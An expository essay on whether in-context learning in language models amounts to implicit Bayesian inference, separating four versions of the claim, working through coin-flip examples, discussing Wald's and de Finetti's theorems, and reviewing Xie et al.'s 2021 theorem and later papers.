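# Does Implicit Bayesian Inference Explain In-Context Learning?

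## In-context learning and what the Bayesian account claims

In-context learning occurs when a trained language model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Since 2021, a leading explanation has been that the model performs implicit Bayesian inference, meaning that it uses the examples as evidence about a hidden task and bases its predictions on the tasks the evidence favours. Critics reply that any system that predicts varied text well must look Bayesian from the outside, so the label explains nothing. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have used the label for four different claims.

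### Training on the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text. At every position, they compute the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and about 0.014 bits if it gave 0.99. Training adjusts the model's weights a little at a time to lower the average loss. Most language models are transformers, neural networks whose central operation, attention, lets the computation at one position in the text use information from earlier positions.

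GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so people were surprised in 2020 when OpenAI's model could also learn from examples in its prompt. Researchers had trained earlier networks to learn from examples, as a post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, but GPT-3 had no such training. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with "Albert Einstein was German" on one line, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" on the next, and then the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt never mentions nationality, and "Marie Curie was" on its own could just as well continue with "born" or "a physicist", but the two finished lines make a nationality the likely continuation. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 also beat the previous best result on LAMBADA, a sentence-completion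 test, by 18%.

The GPT-3 paper's original definition of in-context learning, quoted in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), covers prompts with only an instruction as well as prompts with worked examples. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the term to any adaptation of a model to its context. The Bayesian account was first proposed for worked examples, and most of the evidence concerns that case.

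### A worked case with two coins

The Bayesian vocabulary is easiest to learn from a problem small enough to do by hand, such as the two-token example in the online note *A Research Question*. The tokens can be treated as heads and tails. Each training sequence is generated by picking one of two coins at random and tossing it throughout, without revealing which was picked. One coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. The coin's identity is the latent task, a hidden variable that governs the whole sequence.

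Before any toss, each coin has probability 1/2. Those two numbers are the prior. A head is twice as probable under the 2/3 coin as under the 1/3 coin, so every head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin, and every tail halves them. Suppose that 20 tosses bring 13 heads and 7 tails. Thirteen doublings and seven halvings leave six doublings, which makes the odds 64 to 1. The probabilities of the coins after the tosses, 64/65 and 1/65, are the posterior. To forecast the next toss, take each coin's own forecast and average the two with the posterior as weights:

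64/65 × 2/3 + 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.66

This average is the posterior predictive. In general, the probability of the next token given the prompt is the sum (or integral), over every latent task the prior allows, of the token's probability under that task times the task's posterior probability.

In this example only the lead of heads over tails matters.

| Heads minus tails | Odds for the 2/3 coin | Posterior for that coin | Forecast for heads |
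|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 0.647 |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.662 |

The order of the tosses makes no difference to the result. Statisticians call sequences with this property exchangeable.

A forecaster who knew which coin was in play would have an average log loss of 0.918 bits per toss, and one who always answered 1/2 would have a loss of exactly one bit. The posterior predictive's average loss per toss starts above the informed forecaster's and then falls toward it. Its total excess loss over a sequence of any length is at most one bit, because the half-and-half mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it, and halving a probability adds one bit of log loss.

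The forecast depends on the prior. If every bias between 0 and 1 had been equally likely beforehand, the same 13 heads in 20 tosses would give a forecast of 14/22, or about 0.64. So "the Bayesian forecast" means the forecast under a particular prior, and arguments about whether a model is Bayesian often depend on which prior the speaker has in mind.

### The account of 2021

Xie and colleagues proposed that text resembles the coins on a larger scale. In their model of the training data, each document is generated from a latent concept, which is roughly the document's vocabulary, its format and the relations between its parts. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Predicting well in the middle of a document requires inferring something about its concept from the sentences so far, so next-token training also rewards that inference. The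 worked examples in a prompt supply the same kind of evidence. The lines on Einstein and Gandhi raise the posterior of the biographical concept, the prediction for the third line averages over concepts by posterior weight, and "Polish" comes out as the most likely answer. With more examples the posterior concentrates further. Xie and colleagues assumed that the model fits the distribution of its training text exactly. Unlike the coins, a prompt differs from the data the model learned from, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and they proved a theorem about when the inference still works despite this mismatch.

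### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference may mean any of four things.

The identity claim is a mathematical result with a short proof. If tasks come from a prior and sequences come from tasks, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive for that prior. The idea also applies to other losses. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) works out a toy case with squared error, where the best forecast is the expected value under the posterior. Some statements of the Bayesian account go little further than this. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024), for example, describes pretraining as "equivalent to" forming beliefs from earlier observations. The charge of triviality is correct for this claim. On data from the two coins, saying that a model has nearly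 the lowest possible log loss is the same as saying that its forecasts are nearly the posterior predictive, so neither statement explains the other. The identity is still useful because it gives "Bayesian" a definite numerical meaning, such as a forecast of 0.66 after a lead of six heads, which an actual network may fail to match.

The fit claim is that a trained model matches the posterior predictive of a stated prior on prompts like its training data. Mathematics can't settle whether this holds for actual networks, which have finite size, finite training and an imperfect optimiser. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) state in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that a network equals the posterior predictive only in an idealised limit.

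The Bayesian account fits transformers trained on coin flips very well. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely, and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. They then tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, and each figure has a standard error of 0.015 bits. The first transformer had learned the prior over biases as well as the fact that coins have biases.

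Transformers match the Bayesian predictor less consistently on harder sources. Feder and Urbanke also built sequences from an alphabet of 16 symbols, in which each symbol encoded a pair of independent components and the code changed from one sequence to the next. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor's log loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source. The excess was 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs of two-layer transformers, close to the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor whose prior ignores the pairing. Eight-layer transformers with more training had an excess of 0.040. So the gap to Bayes, meaning the extra log loss of a trained network over the posterior predictive of a stated prior, was about 0.1 bits in the small networks and about 0.002 in the large ones. Feder and Urbanke changed size and training together, so we can't tell which closed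 the gap. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) finds that transformers consistently do worse than the Bayesian optimum when the context leaves many tasks plausible.

Nobody can write down the prior of a commercial-scale language model, so the evidence for these models is weaker. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested large models on biased coin flips and found that they broadly followed Bayesian updating. They attributed the deviations mainly to badly calibrated priors. That may well be right, but when nobody has stated the prior beforehand, choosing one afterward can explain away much of the misfit. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used Bayes' rule to derive a curve for how accuracy grows with the number of examples. On GPT-2 models it matched the accuracy of existing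 curves, which is consistent with the Bayesian account but doesn't prove it.

The extrapolation claim is that the model still predicts as Bayes' rule would on prompts that the training data hardly contain. For example, a transformer that has seen only the 2/3 and 1/3 coins might be given a long run of tosses from a fair coin. Bayes' rule still gives a forecast, but training has barely tested the network on such a run, so a low training loss gives little assurance about its behaviour. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this problem with transformers that learned strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Three networks reached the same minimal test loss but differed greatly in how they completed strings that break the pattern. The researchers had deliberately pushed two of the three in opposite directions with extra training data, so the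 experiment does not measure how much ordinary training runs vary, but it does show that networks with the same test loss can extrapolate very differently.

This matters for the Bayesian account because a prompt of concatenated examples is itself unusual text. In the original experiments, Xie and colleagues trained several networks on synthetic documents and tested them on prompts with 64 examples. On one version of the data, a 16-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of about 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but an accuracy of about 96%. If in-context accuracy depended only on how closely a network fit the training distribution, the transformer should have been more accurate. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the 2021 theoretical result holds under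 specified assumptions and is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

The mechanism claim, the most ambitious, is that the network's internal computation represents a posterior and updates it. Feder and Urbanke, whose transformers match the Bayesian numbers about as closely as anyone's, decline to make this claim. "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", they write. In the two-coin case, a network could keep a running count of heads minus tails and look up the forecast in a stored version of the table above, without averaging over coins. But the count equals the base-2 logarithm of the odds, so a defender might answer that the network does represent the posterior, as log odds. Unless advocates say in advance what would count as representing a posterior, the mechanism claim could become as empty as critics consider the identity claim to be.

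Aswadi and colleagues tested the posterior more directly without examining the network's internals. They gave a transformer, trained on coins of every bias, the start of a sequence, had it generate many long continuations, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. Since a coin's long-run frequency is its bias, the distribution of those shares shows which biases are plausible under the model's predictions. With an empty prompt, the distribution closely matched the prior used in training. With a prompt of 32 tosses containing 5 ones, it closely matched the exact posterior. This test is more informative than comparing single forecasts, because a forecast of 0.5 can come from certainty that the coin is fair or from complete ignorance about which of two oppositely biased coins is being tossed, and only the continuations reveal the difference. But because the method uses only the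 model's outputs, it supports only a stronger claim about how well the model's behavior fits Bayesian inference.

### Rival accounts

According to one rival account, the network runs a learning algorithm, usually proposed to be gradient descent, on the examples as it reads them, so a forward pass through fixed weights acts like a short training run. In a second account, attention copies patterns. When a token recurs, the network looks up what followed it earlier and predicts the same again. In a third, the examples are a cue that lets the network recognise and retrieve a task it already knows.

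The retrieval and gradient-descent accounts compete with the Bayesian account less than their advocates sometimes suggest. The Stanford AI Lab's version of the retrieval account is close to the Bayesian one. In it, the prompt helps the model "locate" a concept from pretraining, and Bayes' rule adds weights on the alternative concepts. Gradient descent is a procedure, and its result can be the posterior predictive. In the regression experiments that Zhou and colleagues survey, transformers matched gradient descent or ridge regression at some sizes and noise levels and converged to the Bayesian estimator as they grew. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the gradient-descent results as "algorithmic realizations of the Bayesian predictor". This interpretation is possible because the identity and fit claims describe the network's outputs and not how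 it computes them. Finding that a transformer runs gradient descent would therefore not affect the fit claim, and would count against the mechanism claim only if the procedure did not represent a posterior in any recognisable form.

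## The mathematical argument that the account is true by definition

The proof of the identity claim takes a few lines and assumes very little, so critics think the result explains nothing about language models.

### The proof

Let x be the prompt and y the next token. A predictor Q is any rule that assigns a probability Q(y | x) to each possible next token after each possible prompt. It takes x as input but not the task.

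If we ran the source of the training sequences very many times and kept only the sequences that begin with x, each task's share of them would be its posterior probability, by Bayes' rule. Within each task's share, y would follow x at the frequency for that task. The overall frequency of y after x would therefore be the average of these frequencies, weighted by the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive, written B(y | x).

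The expected log loss of Q after x is the sum, over every possible y, of B(y | x) × log(1/Q(y | x)). Since log(1/Q) equals log(1/B) + log(B/Q), the sum splits in two:

expected loss of Q = expected loss of B + sum over y of B(y | x) × log(B(y | x)/Q(y | x))

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between B and Q, which can't be negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Applying this to z = Q/B in each term shows that minus the divergence, in natural logarithms, is at most the sum of B × (Q/B − 1). That sum is at most zero because Q's probabilities add up to no more than B's. The divergence is zero only if Q = B for every token. Averaged over prompts, weighted by how often the source produces each, Q's loss exceeds B's by the average divergence, and this excess is zero only if Q and B agree on every prompt that the source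 can produce.

In the two-coin problem, after a lead of six heads, the posterior predictive gives heads a probability of 0.662 and has an expected loss of 0.923 bits on the next toss. A predictor that answers 1/2 has an expected loss of one bit, and the difference of 0.077 bits is the divergence. A predictor that answers 2/3, as if certain of the coin, has an excess loss of less than 0.0001 bits. So a network could come very close to the minimum loss on such prompts without averaging over the two coins.

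The proof places no restriction on Q, which could be a transformer, an LSTM, a person or a printed table of forecasts, so it doesn't depend on attention. It doesn't depend on learning either, because the equation compares finished predictors. Learning matters only for the fit claim, and a network's design can limit the fit however long it trains. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, point out that a transformer whose attention ignores the position of its inputs can't count how often an input repeats, so it can't match a posterior that depends on such counts.

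The derivation in Müller and colleagues also depends little on latent tasks. They first prove that minimising log loss pulls the network's forecasts toward the distribution of an output given an input. They assume that a latent variable generated the data only after this step, which lets them rewrite the distribution as an average over tasks. The proof rests on the fact that the best forecaster gives each token its true frequency in that context. The tasks come from our description of the source, and one source can have many descriptions.

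### The charge of triviality

In sequences of two tosses from the two-coin source, HH and TT each have probability 5/18, and HT and TH each have probability 4/18. The obvious description has two tasks, one per coin, but another has four tasks, one per sequence. In the second description, "task HH" produces two heads with certainty and has a prior of 5/18. If the first toss is heads, it rules out the two tasks that begin with tails and leaves HH and HT at odds of 5 to 4. The forecast for another head is therefore 5/9, or 0.556, the same as the two coins gave after a lead of one. One could even describe the source as a single task, a process whose chance of heads depends on the lead so far, which leaves no task to infer.

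Text can also be described with every possible document as its own task and the document's probability as its prior. Bayesian inference then amounts to ruling out the documents that do not begin with the prompt. All these descriptions assign the same probability to any given sequence, so they share one best predictor, and log loss can't distinguish between them. So saying that a model "infers the latent task" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks.

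A next-token model can count as Bayesian without an outside source. Multiplying its forecasts along a sequence gives a probability for the whole sequence, so every such model defines a joint distribution over texts. If that distribution is taken as the source, with one task per text, the model is its exact posterior predictive. This holds even for an untrained network with random weights. For example, a forecaster who believes that luck evens out might give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, 0.4 after a head and 0.6 after a tail. Over two tosses, this assigns 0.2 each to HH and TT and 0.3 each to HT and TH. With those numbers as a prior over four tasks, Bayes' rule gives a second head after a first a probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is exactly his forecast.

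Even if everyone agrees on the tasks, the prior over them may still be unconstrained. Suppose each task is a coin and the prompt contains three heads in four tosses.

| Prior over the coin's bias | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|
| Two coins, 2/3 and 1/3, equally likely | 0.60 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.667 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2), which favours biases near 0 and 1 | 0.70 |

The last two rows use a standard family of priors, Beta(a, b), which behave as if the forecaster had already seen a heads and b tails. After three heads in four tosses, the forecast is (3 + a)/(4 + a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which gives 4/6, and Beta(1/2, 1/2) gives 3.5/5. A prior concentrated near a bias of 0.2 gives a forecast near 0.2. Every forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is exactly the Bayesian forecast under some prior, so a researcher who chooses the prior after seeing a network's forecast can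 always find a match. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about Bayesian models of human thought.

I think this part of the objection is a little weaker than it looks, because a single prior has to work for all prompts.

If each task is a coin with a fixed probability of heads, then under any prior the forecast doesn't depend on the order of the tosses, and an extra head never lowers the forecast for heads. A forecaster who thinks heads become less likely after a run of heads violates the second condition, so he counts as Bayesian only if we can choose the set of possible tasks as well as the prior.

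### Wald's complete class theorem

Statistical decision theory seems to strengthen the charge. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald compared decision rules by their risk, meaning their expected loss in each possible state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Roughly, by Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. A forecaster with an admissible rule would then count as Bayesian, at least in this limiting sense, even without knowingly using Bayesian methods.

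Every admissible rule is exactly Bayes for some prior if there are finitely many states, the achievable risks form a closed and bounded set, and the statistician may randomise between rules. With infinitely many states, the usual result is that every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. A standard version of the theorem assumes that every state gives some probability to every observation, and that the loss is continuous, strictly convex in the decision and unbounded for extreme decisions. Coin flips show why limits are necessary. Always forecasting the observed frequency of heads is admissible under squared error, and after four tails this rule gives heads a probability of 0. No prior over biases strictly between 0 and 1 produces that forecast, but the forecasts from Beta(ε, ε) priors approach it as ε shrinks toward 0.

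But admissibility is a weak standard. In the two-coin problem, a rule that always forecasts 2/3 is admissible, because no other rule does as well when the 2/3 coin is in play. The rule is exactly Bayesian under a prior that is certain of the 2/3 coin, and its forecasts don't depend on the prompt. So Wald's theorem can't explain in-context learning, since it also covers rules that do none. It doesn't guarantee that a trained network is Bayesian either, because small approximation errors can leave a network slightly worse than some alternative in every state.

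### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that limits how freely we can redescribe a source. For any infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails, there is exactly one prior over biases such that the sequence behaves as if someone drew a bias from that prior and tossed a coin with that bias forever. The bias is the long-run frequency of heads. Later versions extend the theorem from coins to general observations, with an unknown distribution in place of the bias.

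A description with one task per sequence is still possible, but it differs from the description in terms of coins because the tosses within a task are not independent draws from one distribution. The theorem also excludes the forecaster who believes that luck evens out. Under any prior over coins, the probability of HH is the average of the squared bias, which is at least the square of the average bias. This forecaster gives heads probability 1/2, so HH should have probability at least 0.25, but he gives it 0.2.

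The word "infinite" matters because two sources can agree on all short sequences and differ on longer ones. Consider a source that uses a fair coin with probability 8/9, a two-headed coin with probability 1/18 and a two-tailed coin with probability 1/18. It gives every sequence of three tosses the same probability as the original two-coin source does, for example 1/6 for HHH and 1/9 for HHT. But after three heads, the original source gives a fourth head a probability of 0.630, while the new one gives 0.667. A network trained only on sequences of three tosses gets no evidence about which prediction is right.

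Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) base their argument on de Finetti's theorem in *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (later retitled *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*). They start from the model's next-step forecasts instead of positing latent tasks, which nobody observes. If the sequences a model generates are exchangeable, the model has an implied prior, and generating a very long continuation of a prompt amounts to drawing a task from the posterior. They call this observation "tautological" and credit it to de Finetti.

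They add a result about long prompts. Suppose an exchangeable model's implied prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the task that best approximates the true source. Then, under regularity conditions, the model's average excess loss over that task shrinks roughly as log T/T, where T is the length of the sequence. This is a substantive result, since a model without the required structure need not behave this way. Transformers normally receive information about position, so exchangeability isn't automatic. Ye and colleagues tried to induce it by shuffling the training data, adding a penalty to the loss and altering which tokens attention could reach. Altering attention worked best, and they report large gains in recovering the posterior with 41 times fewer parameters.

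They state that a one-layer transformer without positional information defines an exchangeable model for any fixed weights, because attention ignores the order of its inputs. But ignoring the order of past tosses is weaker than exchangeability. Suppose a forecaster predicts two tosses, giving heads probability 1/2 on the first, then 0.9 after a head and 0.3 after a tail. Its predictions can't depend on the order of past tosses, because there is at most one, yet HT has probability 0.05 and TH has 0.15. The sequence isn't exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to it.

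Natural text departs much further from exchangeability. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that text is not exchangeable at the level of syntax, so they apply de Finetti's theorem to a document's topics instead. Ye and colleagues restrict their claims to larger units, such as whole documents or question-answer pairs. The worked examples in a prompt are plausibly exchangeable, and *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests language models for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have on exchangeable data. The theorem therefore gives "latent task" a definite meaning for prompts made of exchangeable examples, but someone still has to specify the tasks for other text.

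### A prior stated in advance

A simpler answer to the objection about free priors is to state the prior before looking at the network. The posterior predictive then gives specific probabilities that the network may fail to match. Feder and Urbanke built sequences from 64 symbols in which the next symbol depends on the current one, and all these dependencies share an unknown preference for certain symbols. They tested a transformer's predictions when the current symbol appears for the first time, so the sequence contains no record of what follows it. The exact Bayesian predictor can still use what followed other symbols. In the setting with the most concentrated preferences, after 64 tokens, a predictor based only on symbol counts did 0.211 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor (standard error 0.049), while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse (standard error 0.011). When Feder and Urbanke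 trained on a source without shared preferences, the transformer's predictions after a symbol's first appearance were almost uniform, as Bayes' rule requires.

Stating the prior also makes it possible to find that a network is not Bayesian. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) proves the squared-error version of the identity, in which the best estimator is the posterior mean under the distribution of training tasks. The term "non-Bayesian" in its title makes sense only because that distribution is a fixed prior from which a network can depart.

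Assumptions about the tasks can have consequences even without a fully specified prior. Arora and colleagues assume a limited set of tasks, each with a prior weight and a typical probability for an example, and they treat every example as an identical update. After n examples, a task's posterior weight is then proportional to its prior times its example probability raised to the power n. Suppose one task has prior 0.1 and gives each example a probability of 0.9, while another has prior 0.9 and gives each a probability of 0.5. The expected probability of the next example is 0.54 with no examples, 0.77 after five and 0.89 after ten. Whatever the weights, this expected probability never falls as examples accumulate, so a prompt whose extra examples reliably lowered it would count against the model. But the weights come from fitting the curve to data, so a good fit is weaker evidence than Feder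 and Urbanke's.

### Moving the explanation to the training data

A defender can also accept that the identity is trivial and still use it. If the best predictor depends only on the source, then the source determines whether in-context learning improves prediction. If every training sequence came from the same coin, the posterior predictive would give the same forecast after every prompt, and learning from context would not help. With two coins, learning from context lowers the loss by at most 0.082 bits per toss, which is the reduction from knowing the coin. Xie and colleagues made this kind of argument when they traced in-context learning to the long-range coherence of documents. Their finding that LSTMs also learn in context fits this explanation better than one that depends on attention.

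The structure of the data can also explain odd-looking behaviour. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer only on step functions, which jump once from one level to another, and then gave it points along a sloped line. Its predictions were smooth, with the same shape as the exact posterior predictive. No single step function is smooth, but many steps with jumps at different places are compatible with noisy points on a slope, and their average rises gradually. The identity gives the general principle, the prior over step functions gives the specific prediction, and the experiment shows that the network comes close to that prediction.

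This explanation is incomplete because it assumes that training finds something near the optimum. Internet text surely contains a mixture of tasks that makes prompts informative, but without a description of that mixture, the explanation also predicts little about language models beyond the fact that context helps.

### The identity as an explanation or a proof

Several papers from 2026 overstate what the identity settles. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, defines in-context learning as a setting in which a black-box function approximates the posterior predictive. Under that definition the Bayesian account can't be false, because a network that learned from examples in some other way would not count as doing in-context learning. The definition is harmless as vocabulary for a method, but it can't be evidence about language models.

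*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) argues that because the Bayes rule minimises the pretraining loss, "a well-trained Transformer performs approximate Bayesian inference in context". "Well-trained" is ambiguous. If it means having nearly the lowest possible loss, the conclusion restates the identity for prompts like the training data. If it means having had a lot of training, the conclusion is empirical and needs experiments. "Performs" also suggests the mechanism claim, which the argument doesn't establish.

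*TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tabular data, starts from the same premise but with better justification. It builds on prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers that developers train on synthetic tables drawn from a prior they chose. Because the developers know the prior and the rows of a table are plausibly exchangeable, the posterior predictive is a well-defined target. The identity justifies a design here, and the developers can check how closely the network matches the target.

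*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* states the identity as a theorem with two parts. The first is that the posterior predictive uniquely minimises expected log loss. The second defines a predictor's "Bayes Gap" as its excess loss over the posterior predictive, then concludes that its excess loss equals its Bayes Gap. The paper assumes that the network is rich enough to approximate the optimum but doesn't bound how close a given network comes. It also classes the effect of example order on real transformers as "algorithmic deviations from this ideal rather than violations of the assumption". That is reasonable if the paper is only describing an ideal, but if it is defending the claim that real transformers fit the ideal, any failure to fit could be excused the same way.

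The most substantial of these papers is Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. They study regression, where each prompt contains examples of an unknown function and the network must predict the function's value at a new point. Their starting equation splits the expected squared error in two:

error = Bayes Gap + Posterior Variance

The Bayes Gap is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. The Posterior Variance is the uncertainty that remains for anyone who has seen only the prompt, and it is the same for every predictor. The two coins again serve as a check. After a lead of six heads, a predictor that estimates the bias at 1/2 is off by 1/6 whichever coin is in play, so its squared error is 1/36, or 0.0278. Its squared distance from the posterior mean is 0.0261 and the posterior variance is 0.0017,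 which add up to 0.0278. Wakayama and Suzuki say that this step is "just a Bayes-risk identity" and holds for any model, so their other theorems have to justify the word "provably" in the title.

One of these results bounds the Bayes Gap after training on N prompts of p examples each. If the network has the best size for the amount of data, the bound falls roughly as (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)) + 1/N, where d is the number of input features plus one and α, at most 1, measures how smoothly the posterior mean varies with the prompt. This goes beyond the identity because it implies that a network trained on enough data approaches the target, and it gives a rate. The rate can be very slow. With 19 input features and α = 1, the exponent is −1/11, so halving the main term takes about 2,000 times as much data.

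The theorem also covers a simplified network, in which attention gives every example equal weight, and it assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss. Its proof would work for other smooth targets that don't depend on the order of the examples, and Wakayama and Suzuki note that its ideas don't depend on a specific Bayesian formulation. So the theorem is mainly about how much data such a network needs to learn a smooth function. That function is the posterior mean because of the identity.

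Another theorem concerns prompts drawn from several types of task, such as linear and curved functions. It bounds the Posterior Variance by the error that the best method could guarantee if it knew the type, plus a penalty for not knowing it. The penalty falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each new example on average favours the true type over the others. Rare types need more examples, because one part of the penalty is multiplied by 99 for a type that makes up 1% of prompts, but only by 1 for a type that makes up half. The theorem is about the exact Bayesian predictor, so it applies to networks only as far as the Bayes Gap is small.

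Wakayama and Suzuki tested the theory with a standard GPT-2 architecture trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks, for which they could compute the exact posterior mean. The Bayes Gap generally shrank as the number of prompts or their length grew. A curve based on both quantities explained 91% of the variation in the gap, against 3% for the number of prompts alone and 2% for their length alone. The combined curve had a clear advantage because they had pooled runs that varied both quantities, and they claim support only for the general form of the bound, not its constants or exponents. With enough pretraining, the network's error closely tracked that of the exact Bayesian predictor, and after a few examples it approached the error of a predictor that knew the type of task. These measurements are good evidence for the fit claim on this mixture, whereas the identity would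 have held even if the network's predictions had been far from the posterior mean.

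## What the mathematics implies for prompts unlike the training data

The identity claim is about an average over the training distribution. A network can come close to the lowest possible average loss and still make large errors on prompts that the training source rarely produces. Prompts made of worked examples are usually among these.

### What a low average loss allows

Let e be a network's expected gap to Bayes on the next token, averaged over prompts from the training source. The gap on each prompt is a divergence, so it can't be negative, and good forecasts on some prompts can't cancel errors on others. A set of prompts with total probability d therefore contributes at most e to the average, and the average gap inside the set can be as large as e/d. If e is 0.01 bits and d is 0.000001, the limit is 10,000 bits. A real network is very unlikely to come near that figure, because it would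 have to give practically no probability to tokens that do follow, but the limit is too high to rule out any realistic error on these prompts.

Much smaller errors can still spoil a prediction. Suppose that on some rare prompts the posterior predictive gives heads a probability of 0.662, and the network gives it 0.01. The gap on those prompts is about 3.5 bits. If they make up a millionth of the training distribution, the average loss rises by 0.0000035 bits, far too little to notice. Feder and Urbanke's large transformers, the best networks in the previous experiments, had a gap of about 0.002 bits on their harder source. This guarantees an average gap below 0.1 bits only on sets of prompts that make up more than 2% of the training distribution.

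The loss gives no guarantee on prompts of probability zero. Suppose the training source used only a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. The prompt "heads, tails" is impossible under both, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The posterior is therefore undefined, and there is no Bayesian forecast for the network to match. The 2/3 and 1/3 coins don't have this problem, because every sequence has nonzero probability under both.

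Reizinger and colleagues based their argument on this kind of prompt. In their language of a's followed by an equal number of b's, no valid string begins "abaa", so a model's completions of that prompt don't affect its loss. Yet transformers with ordinary training completed it with equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases on average, while untrained ones never did. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, which are tendencies of the architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. If they are right, sensible behaviour on an impossible prompt is evidence about those biases, and the identity can't explain it.

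### The 2021 theorem

Xie and colleagues knew that prompts are improbable under the training distribution, and they designed their theorem to show that Bayesian inference can succeed anyway.

The training documents come from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves through a sequence of hidden states, each of which emits a token and depends only on the state before it. In a biography, the states might stand for a name, a nationality and an occupation. The latent concept sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. To produce a document, the source draws a concept from the prior and runs that concept's model from beginning to end. The training distribution is therefore a mixture of hidden Markov models, much as the two-coin source is a mixture of coins.

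A prompt consists of n examples of k tokens each, followed by a test input. In each example, the first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last is the output. A delimiter, such as a new line, separates the examples. All the examples share one concept, the prompt concept, but each starts from a newly drawn hidden state instead of continuing from the previous example. The transitions within an example are therefore normal, but those between examples can be very unlike the ones in the training data.

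The theorem states that, as the number of examples grows, the most probable answer under the training distribution becomes the most probable answer under the prompt concept. It covers only which answer is most probable, not how probable that answer is.

Some of the assumptions concern the delimiter. Certain hidden states always emit it, and no other state ever does. Moving to one of these states must also not be much more likely under another concept than under the prompt concept, or the delimiters would count as evidence for the wrong concept. Another assumption requires the distribution of an example's starting states to be close to the distribution of states that follow a delimiter in training. The total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, must be less than a quarter of the gap between the probabilities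 of the best and second-best answers. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the distance must be below 0.175. The well-specification assumption requires the prompt concept to be one of the concepts in the training mixture. The remaining conditions mainly ensure that the prompt has some probability under the prompt concept, so that the posterior can concentrate on it.

The proof compares the prompt concept with each rival. Every example multiplies the odds between them. The tokens inside an example favour the prompt concept on average, while the join before it may favour the rival by a limited amount. The prompt concept wins if, for every rival, the following distinguishability condition holds:

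evidence per example > start error + delimiter error

The evidence is the average divergence between the forecasts under the prompt's distribution and under the rival concept, summed over the k tokens of an example. The start error is log(1/c₈), where c₈ is a lower bound on the probability of any starting state under the prompt concept. The delimiter error is 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃). Here c₂ is an upper bound on the probability of moving to a delimiter state under a rival, c₁ is a lower bound on the same probability under the prompt concept, and c₃ and c₄ bound the probability that a document begins in a delimiter state.

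For example, suppose c₂ is twice c₁, c₄ is twice c₃ and c₈ is 1/8. The delimiter error and the start error are then 3 bits each, so each example must supply more than 6 bits of evidence against every rival. If each token supplies one bit, examples of seven tokens are long enough, and the odds against a rival at least double with each example on average. With six tokens, the condition fails however many examples the prompt contains, because every new example adds another join. Longer examples can meet the condition because they contain more evidence per join.

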